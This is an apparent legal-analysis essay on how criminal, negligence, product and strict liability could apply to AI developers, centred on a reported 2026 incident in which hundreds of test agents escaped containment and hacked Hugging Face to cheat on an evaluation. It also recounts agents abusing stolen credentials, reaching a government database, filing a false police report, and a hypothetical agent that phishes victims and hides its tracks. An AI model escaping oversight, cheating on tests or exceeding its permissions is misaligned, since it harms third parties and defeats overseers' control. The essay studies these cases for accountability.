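In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation with reduced safeguards, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on the evaluation. About 700 agents took part. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the conduct would have been a string of crimes had humans done it, but that no existing offence squarely fits. For example, the main federal hacking statute punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they intentionally broke into it, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. State authorities have turned to other powers. Slabe notes that Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law, and Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department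 of Justice has served an investigative subpoena.

Slabe proposes an offence modelled on a British one that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's version, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe calls this in substance a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. American courts would probably allow the reversal, since *Patterson v. New York* (1977) lets states require defendants to prove defences that do not negate an element of the crime.

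The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat a company's AI as its employee, so that existing corporate liability would apply. Slabe objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards, and that a court would still have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of conduct.

Both proposals apply only after something has gone wrong, whereas an endangerment offence would punish creating the risk. The Model Penal Code already makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Prosecutors could try to apply that to the release of a model, but courts might well find the danger too remote if it depended on an unknown person's later crime. A purpose-built offence could remove that doubt by specifying the abilities and conduct it covers.

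The best argument for an endangerment offence is that if two developers ignore the same warning but only one's model leads to deaths, homicide law applies only to that developer. A conviction after a biological attack comes too late to prevent the deaths. An endangerment charge could also lead to court supervision of the company while the model is still on sale.

Without an actual disaster, the prosecutor has to prove the size of a risk that experts dispute. Slabe objects to strict criminal liability because convicting careful companies weakens the condemnation that a conviction carries and deters useful work. The same objection would apply to any offence that juries interpreted loosely. Cutinello also reports that Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told the Illinois hearing that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. That argument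 is more persuasive when a chatbot expresses opinions than when an agent carries out a break-in.

Uthmeier's own proposal, the broadest, would impose criminal penalties on any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News. His office has not released the full wording, as The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove any mental state. Without such a requirement, a small firm reselling someone else's model could be guilty because of an ability that neither it nor the developer had reason to suspect.

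An offence limited to recklessness would avoid that result, but it would depend heavily on what companies write down, because a prosecutor would need evidence of awareness, such as an email raising concerns or an alarming test score. Under Slabe's offence, the company itself would need records to prove that it had been careful.

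## Negligence: what a reasonable developer would have found

A person who sues a developer for negligence does not need to prove that it knew about a dangerous capability, because failing to discover the capability can itself be negligent. American developers already face this standard. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them, because state courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law.

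### What the plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a foreseeable kind of harm as a result. For example, if a driver's brakes fail after six years without a check and he injures a cyclist, he has breached his duty of care to the cyclist by skipping the checks. The breach caused the injury if a mechanic would have found the fault. The harm was foreseeable because brake checks are meant to prevent collisions.

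A developer's duty of care is rarely disputed when someone suffers bodily injury or damage to property. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who were never its customers (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). The duty is much narrower towards people who lose only money or suffer only distress. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property.

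AI models will often cause losses of this sort. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a consumer, who would have no negligence claim against the developer under existing law. He proposes that courts widen the duty to require developers to take care not to release agents that do things a person could not lawfully do.

The plaintiff must show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and the explosion badly burned one of them. Britain's highest court accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but still held the Post Office responsible because burns are the obvious danger of leaving lamps within reach of children. American courts reason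 similarly. A developer that releases a model with strong hacking skills could therefore be liable even if it could not have foreseen which hospital an attacker would choose or which software flaw the model would find.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a judge describes it. By 2023, every leading developer could foresee "a cyberattack", but "hundreds of agents attack a company in order to cheat on a test" sounds surprising. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. The same difficulty arises when a criminal misuses a model, because unforeseeable misuse usually breaks the legal link between the developer and the injury. The industry's public warnings make it harder for developers to argue that misuse was unforeseeable,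 though some courts have protected gun makers from liability for criminal misuse even when it was foreseeable.

### A duty to find out

In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), New York's highest court upheld a verdict against Buick after the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and Donald MacPherson's car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and did not know it was weak, but it had breached its duty by failing to make a reasonable inspection, which would have found the defect. A company that builds a service on somebody else's model is in a similar position, although it can usually inspect much less than the model's developer can.

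A developer's expertise raises the standard of care. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker who had inhaled asbestos for decades sued manufacturers of asbestos insulation. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant following the research and testing their own products. None of them had tested how its insulation affected the workers who installed it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should know the published methods of eliciting a model's capabilities, and a low score from a method the field has abandoned would do little to show reasonable care.

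No company can run every possible test, so courts need some way to decide how much is enough. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. For a dangerous-capability test, *P* has several parts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has some ability, and the test would detect it 60% of the time. If the developer releases the model without detecting the ability, there is a 2% chance of a $500 million loss, which detection would have allowed it to prevent. On average, the test then prevents a loss of

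0.05 × 0.6 × 0.02 × $500 million = $300,000.

A reasonable developer would run this test if it cost $100,000 but not if it cost $2 million. If the previous model came close to having the ability, however, the chance that the new model has it might be 50% instead of 5%. The test would then prevent $3 million of losses on average, and skipping it to save $2 million would be negligent.

These figures are invented, and juries rarely do such calculations. But the formula explains why a leading developer may have to test each new model more thoroughly than the last, while a small firm that adapts a modest model for customer service may need to do very little testing. It also means that a remote chance of a very large loss can justify an expensive test.

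### What everyone else does

A court may find developers negligent even if they ran the same tests as their competitors, a defense they will often raise. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing storm warnings on the radio, but these two had no working radios. Most tug owners at the time did not supply them. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible on appeal anyway. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

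Industry custom is still useful evidence, but it helps plaintiffs more than defendants. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a strong sign of negligence, while following them gives a company only a good argument that it was not negligent. The same imbalance applies to regulations, which judges usually treat as a minimum.

The *T.J. Hooper* matters more for AI than for most industries because a handful of companies set the custom, and they compete to release first. If all of them stopped testing next year whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, none could defend itself by pointing to the others. Hand's point is limited, though, because the radio sets the tug owners lacked were cheap and already on sale. He did not blame them for lacking equipment that had not been invented.

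### When no known precaution would have worked

Gabriel Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. If nobody yet knows how to train such behaviour out of a model, they may not be able to name one.

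Weil doubts that courts would consider the victims' argument that the developer should not have released the model at all. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, judges ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects them to be equally narrow with AI and ask only whether the company used well-established safety techniques.

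Ramakrishnan defends negligence against scholars who want to replace it with stricter rules, Weil among them. He argues that the duty of care covers the decision to release, so a developer can be negligent for releasing a model despite a risk it does not know how to remove. His 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung contains a case much like Weil's, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They think it plausible that the developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against a dangerous malfunction, even though it did not predict the hacking.

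Weil's first premise is that courts judge how people do things, not whether they should do them. This is true of broad choices such as buying an SUV, but less true of a decision to do something on a particular occasion. Suppose a driver's brakes sometimes fail without warning and no mechanic can find out why. If he takes the car down a mountain road, he can't defend himself by saying that nobody knew how to repair it, because he could have left it at home. Releasing a particular model on a particular day is this kind of decision. A claim that nobody should build general-purpose agents is more like a claim that nobody should buy SUVs, and Weil is probably right that courts would reject it.

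Even if no training method reliably removes the behaviour, a developer can take other precautions, such as delaying a launch, restricting access or limiting what an agent may do without a person's approval. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without having to work out how to remove its hacking skill. Weil's agent hides its tracks, which might defeat monitoring, but a cap on the number of emails it could send would still have protected most of the victims.

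Ramakrishnan's argument is weakest where the risk is known but small. Releasing an otherwise useful agent may well be reasonable even if it does something seriously harmful once in ten million tasks. Ramakrishnan regards this as an advantage of negligence, because the benefits to everyone else count in the developer's favour, and a stricter rule might lead developers to hold back valuable abilities. But the person whose identity the agent stole gets no compensation under this rule. A jury would also have to weigh the benefits of a product with hundreds of millions of users against its dangers to find the release itself negligent, and many judges would be reluctant to allow that.

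Ramakrishnan therefore has the better argument when the developer knew, or should have known, of a serious risk at release. Weil is right that when a careful developer is truly surprised, or reasonably accepts a small risk, nobody has been negligent and the victim must bear the loss. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to fill that gap. It would make the developer strictly liable if the plaintiff proved that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

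### Blaming the model

California's Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 statute, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached a compatible view in a 2026 draft statement on AI harms. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear responsibility, so courts can use the existing rules of negligence to decide which people or companies should be held responsible for what it does. A developer therefore could not shift the blame to its model as it might to a human criminal. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and that argument may defeat a claim in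 England, but the model's autonomy alone should not.

### Would another test have stopped it?

Even a plaintiff who proves that the developer should have tested more must show that better testing would probably have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer skips a standard hacking test and a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital's network. There is an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the ability. If it had, there is a 90% chance that the developer would have added safeguards, and those safeguards would have had a 60% chance of stopping this attacker. The chance that the test would have prevented the attack is

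0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 43%.

Civil plaintiffs have to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused their harm, so the hospital loses even though the developer was plainly careless. The probability of causation falls further if the attacker could have switched to another company's model. Some victims will not get as far as arguing causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

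The developer's published policy can help the plaintiff show that a high test score would have changed the developer's conduct. If the company promised to withhold any model that scored above a certain threshold, it can hardly argue that it would have released the model anyway. Withholding the model would also have been more likely to stop the attack than adding a filter, which strengthens the plaintiff's argument that testing would have prevented the harm.

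Courts have occasionally helped plaintiffs when the defendant's breach deprived them of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court noted that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, and made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths. A skipped test also deprives the plaintiff of evidence, because its result would have shown what the developer could have known before release. But the motel had broken a specific safety statute, and a court might not extend the rule to a developer that had only failed to take reasonable care.

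### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Proving the breach is also expensive. A plaintiff may need experts, years of litigation and access to the developer's internal records, and even then may not find a particular mistake. The National Law Review reports that developers may argue that nobody can trace a model's specific output to a specific piece of programming. Ramakrishnan thinks that most victims of egregious behaviour could eventually find enough evidence of negligence, but he worries that the cost and uncertainty reduce what they can get in a settlement and may deter them from suing.

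Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule. If the plaintiff shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even if the plaintiff has no expert and no other evidence of a breach. The rule would cover model conduct that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. One example is a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her. The jury could still find for the developer. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

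Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a passer-by. The passer-by could not say what had gone wrong inside the building, but barrels usually fall out of windows only when someone has been careless, so the merchant had to show that he had not been negligent.

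The comparison is imperfect, because models from careful developers also misbehave. A single bad conversation out of billions is much weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. The better justification for the rule is that the developer has the training records, test results and logs, and the victim does not. Letting the jury decide gives the developer a good reason to produce those records, and a careful developer would benefit from doing so.

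The rule would help victims less when somebody misused the unplanned capability. If a criminal asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and it does, the model has done what its user asked. The hospital could argue that people expect a commercial model to refuse such requests, but a security researcher may legitimately make the same request. The rule fits much better when an agent attacks the hospital unasked.

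### A week of testing: Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, took his own life. They say that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him over several months. Their case is more about how a model tends to behave than what it can do, but it shows how both sides in a negligence suit can use the same testing.

The Raines allege that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's May 2024 launch to get ahead of a Google announcement, compressing months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It says that he broke its terms of use, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o went through thorough mental-health testing before release.

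A week of evaluation may be enough for automated tests that finish overnight, but far too short for studying how a model treats someone who confides in it for months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A week of simulated long conversations might have found that weakness, which six months of single-question tests would have missed. The length of the evaluation therefore matters less than whether a reasonable developer in 2024 would have tested long conversations, and whether OpenAI would have acted on the results.

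The Raines also allege that, after the release, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the company had a warning about this particular user, and the jury can ask why nobody acted on it, without having to decide what better tests would have shown. In October 2025, the family accused OpenAI of intentional misconduct, alleging that it had weakened its suicide safeguards before Adam died.

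Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the Raines could show a jury the conversations and rest their case on breach. OpenAI would then need to show what its testing had covered, and calling it "thorough" would not be enough. Similar suits are pending. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose mental illness and suicide they also blame on GPT-4o. In June 2026 a California court consolidated 12 product liability cases against OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

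### California and the Hugging Face break-in

In the Raine case, one difficult question is whether the right test existed. California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face concerns how OpenAI ran its tests. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

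California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community. By contrast, Florida's June suit over ChatGPT includes an ordinary negligence claim, as PPC Land notes.

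California's choice of laws affects what it must prove about OpenAI's state of mind. Courts generally do not require intent, or even carelessness, under the Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance can require more. In 2017, an appeals court upheld paint manufacturers' liability in a suit by California cities and counties over lead in old houses, because the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing that it was hazardous. This may be why Bonta alleges knowledge.

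The state also avoids the economic loss problem. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it might have to show that the attack had damaged its property, not just cost it money. Bonta can instead seek an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has reported to his office counted as one violation, the total would be only about $200,000 per defendant. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, but the order is likely to matter more.

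Although the state does not sue for negligence, much of its argument would suit a negligence case. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI was probably reckless if it saw the signs and ignored them, but at most negligent if it missed them. Evidence about who read which alert, and when, could show which happened.

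Any of the 80 incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would be strong evidence that it should have expected another. Later ones cannot show what was foreseeable in July, but they support the claim that the danger continues.

OpenAI would struggle to argue that no one could have imagined such an attack. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate to cheat on an evaluation, but the law did not require anyone to foresee the explosion in the manhole either. Weil's worry about missing precautions also hardly applies here, because a developer can cut off a test network from the internet or monitor what leaves it without understanding why agents cheat.

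OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its goals. He also said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company deserves credit for the improvements, and courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use later repairs to prove earlier negligence.

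The comparison with other labs is less helpful to OpenAI. Four nonprofit groups make much the same point against the whole industry in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They allege that agents have also gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the problem is common, OpenAI may be no worse than its competitors, but it also had more reason to expect trouble. Common practice did not excuse the owners of the *T.J. Hooper*, even though most tugs had no radio.

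## Product liability and strict liability

A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, even if its model later helps someone shut down a hospital, but strict liability can still require it to pay damages. Courts apply strict liability mainly to sellers of defective products and to people who engage in unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. It seems well suited to unplanned capabilities because a court does not have to ask what the developer knew. In product cases, however, knowledge still matters in deciding whether a product is defective and in a defence that most European countries allow.

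### Three kinds of defect

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California waitress sued after a bottle exploded in her hand. She won under *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer negligence from the nature of the accident. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule. He thought a manufacturer should pay for injuries from defective products whether or not it had been careless, because customers can hardly know how a factory works. American courts adopted much of his rule in the 1960s, and they now recognise three kinds of defect.

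A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable no matter how carefully it inspected its bottles.

A *design defect* affects every item in the product line. In most states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A *warning defect* is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

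Design and warning claims usually depend on what the maker knew or could have known, because a maker cannot design around or warn about a danger that nobody could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a shipyard electrician sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn him. The California Supreme Court let the manufacturers argue, even under strict liability, that the best science of the time could not have revealed the danger. Ramakrishnan regards most design and warning claims as close to negligence in substance.

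An unplanned capability, such as hacking skill, is almost never a manufacturing defect, because every copy of a model has the same parameters and therefore the same skill. A victim would have to argue that the design was defective because the developer should have removed the skill or added a filter. Removing the skill is difficult, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A filter is a more promising alternative design, but the developer can reply that it would also block security teams.

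Some states, including California, also accept a *consumer expectations* test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan calls this arguably the only truly strict form of design liability. The test fits a case in which a chatbot urges a child to kill himself better than one in which a criminal uses a model's hacking skill to attack a hospital, because the hospital was not a consumer of the model. Ramakrishnan also worries that product law could lead jurors to give consumers' interests too much weight compared with those of everyone else a model affects.

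### Whether a model is a product

Product liability rules apply only if a model is a product. The first major ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

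That distinction could help a plaintiff who complains that an agent broke into a computer, because a break-in is hard to describe as expressing an idea. But a trial judge issued the ruling at an early stage, and it does not bind other courts. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review it.

Courts disagree about whether other software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms are products, while a state judge in California held that the platforms are not, but let the negligence claims continue. The California court handling 12 consolidated cases against OpenAI will therefore find support for either answer.

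Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would give people a federal claim against AI developers based on product liability principles. The bill was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026, and it will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Even a clear ruling that models are products would leave gaps, because product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes commercially. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had not sold or distributed them. Ramakrishnan gives other examples, such as a thief who steals a poorly guarded model, or a developer that publishes a model's parameters without a commercial motive. Courts could stretch the rules to cover such cases, but because product liability normally extends to everyone in the chain of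 distribution, a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app might then be liable for the model's defects.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must write it into their national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market from that day on. The original text covered only products that reached the market after that day, and the old rules covered only those that reached it before, so a correction in May 2026 added products that reach the market on the day itself.

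The directive defines software as a product, and its recitals (introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles) confirm that this includes AI systems, even those that customers can only use over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that publishes a model's parameters to attract paying customers would probably not qualify for this exemption.

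Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, or property and data used only for work. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital has no claim, but an injured patient may have one.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that it did not expect an ability.

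Most language models do not learn after release, so a skill that users discover six months later was usually there from the start. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer whose product became defective only after sale, but not if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, so a developer whose own update introduced the skill is not excused either. An update can also make the model legally a new product if it changes the model's performance and increases its risk in a way that the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee.

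The claimant must still prove that the ability made the model defective. This is the hardest step when a criminal misused the model, because the same ability has lawful uses. The claim is stronger if the model planned an attack for an anonymous user without any check. Listing the danger in the terms of use would not protect the developer, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Once the claimant proves a defect, the criminal's role does not reduce the developer's liability.

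#### Evidence and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

Article 10 creates the same presumption if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The example in the recitals is an exploding glass bottle, like the one that injured the waitress in *Escola*. An agent that attacks a stranger's computer without being asked might count as an obvious malfunction, so this presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence.

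Courts must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. Article 9 does not penalise a developer for never running a test, because there is no result to disclose.

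### Knowledge that anyone could have found

The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) makes knowledge relevant again in European law. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence from the 1985 rules in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

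Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act, a producer's defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, since a producer could escape liability by showing that it had taken the industry's usual precautions. The court agreed with much of the Commission's interpretation of the defence. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge that exists, whatever the industry's usual practice, and the law presumes that the producer has that knowledge. The Commission still lost, because it had not shown that British courts would apply a different standard.

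The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria whose findings appear only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of them. For AI, secrecy is the more likely obstacle. If one company invents a way to elicit hacking skill from a model and tells nobody, its competitors would not have access to it.

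The 2001 English judgment *A v National Blood Authority* limits the defence further. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period it could not tell which bags. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability for defective blood products*, a producer cannot use the defence if it knew of the defect or should have known of it from accessible information, even if no precaution could have avoided the harm.

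An injured person could argue that developers are in the same position as the blood service, because they know that some general models acquire dangerous skills, even if they cannot always tell which. The comparison is imperfect, because the bags of blood were one familiar product with one familiar fault, whereas each new model is a new design. Knowing that models sometimes surprise their makers is more like knowing that new medicines sometimes have side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no drug company could use it. But knowledge that models of a certain size and training can usually hack is much closer to what the blood service knew.

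Countries may also exclude the defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep these exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific kinds of product and justify it as proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore exclude the defence for AI models, but it would first have to submit the measure to the Commission and wait up to six months.

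### A model released in 2027

Suppose a developer releases a model over the internet in March 2027, and the model turns out to be able to plan intrusions into computer networks. In November a criminal uses it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Monitoring equipment fails, and a patient suffers a lasting injury. The patient proves that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The developer relies on the development-risk defence.

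| Facts | Is the defence open? |
|---|---|
| A published test would have revealed the skill in March, but the developer did not run it | No |
| Only a competitor had such a test, and it kept the test secret | Probably |
| No test could reveal the skill until researchers published a better elicitation method in June | Probably not, because the developer could still update the model in November |
| The same, but the attack happened in May | Probably |
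| The same, but the criminal used a copy of the parameters that the developer had published in March | Unclear |

If a published test existed, the developer's reasons for not running it don't matter. In a negligence case, a developer could reasonably skip a $2 million test that would prevent only $300,000 of losses on average. Under Article 11, the same developer would lose because the test made the defect discoverable. The developer could argue that the test was unreliable and might have missed the skill, but that is unlikely to succeed because Article 11 requires the developer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

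The case is harder when someone invents a better elicitation method. The 1985 rules considered only what people could know when the product went on sale. The new directive also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Article 11 joins the two with "or", so a developer might argue that it only has to prove that people could not have known of the defect in March. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer must keep up with new methods. Neither passage gives the developer a grace period, though a court might allow a few days to respond.

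For a May attack, the developer would have to show that every method available at the time would have missed the skill. Showing this is easier if the developer kept the March version and can let experts test it with those methods. Legal commentary on Mondaq notes that establishing the state of knowledge at a past date can be very difficult. This may partly explain why a study for the Commission by Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, found that use of the defence was still rather limited.

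A developer that published its model's parameters can release a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. A court might decide that the developer's control of the March version ended on publication. Later discoveries would then not count against the developer, so one that gave up all power to repair its model would keep the defence longer than one that kept that power.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

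American law has a stricter rule that requires neither a defect nor the sale of a product. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble even if they did everything properly, and someone who keeps a tiger must likewise pay for injuries it causes. Courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain very risky even when people take reasonable care.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should hold developers of the most advanced AI systems strictly liable. Safety techniques are immature, so a company can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. Companies also know more about their models than regulators do, and Weil wants them to use that knowledge. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to delay a release until safety methods improve. Weil does not expect strict liability to hold back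 useful products, because it would discourage a release only when the expected harm approached the benefits.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed a strict liability statute for developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Harm would be totalled over 12 months, so a series of smaller attacks could meet these thresholds. Developers could not use the model's unexpected behaviour as a defence.

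Illinois's failed SB 3444 also used the thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion, but reaching them could have shielded a developer from liability instead of making it liable without fault.

The Institute's bill treats published parameters differently. For five years after release, the developer would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes caused by later versions of the model. This brings back the question of whether the harm was foreseeable, which strict liability is supposed to avoid. A developer could claim that nobody could have foreseen the ability, though for hacking or biological weapons it would have to explain why its industry's own warnings didn't make the ability foreseeable.

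### Lost benefits and disputed boundaries

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of what they make. Suppose releasing a capability would bring society $100 million in benefits and cause $40 million of harm on average, for a net gain of $60 million. If the developer would earn only $15 million, strict liability would leave it with a $25 million loss, so it would withhold the capability. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would release it.

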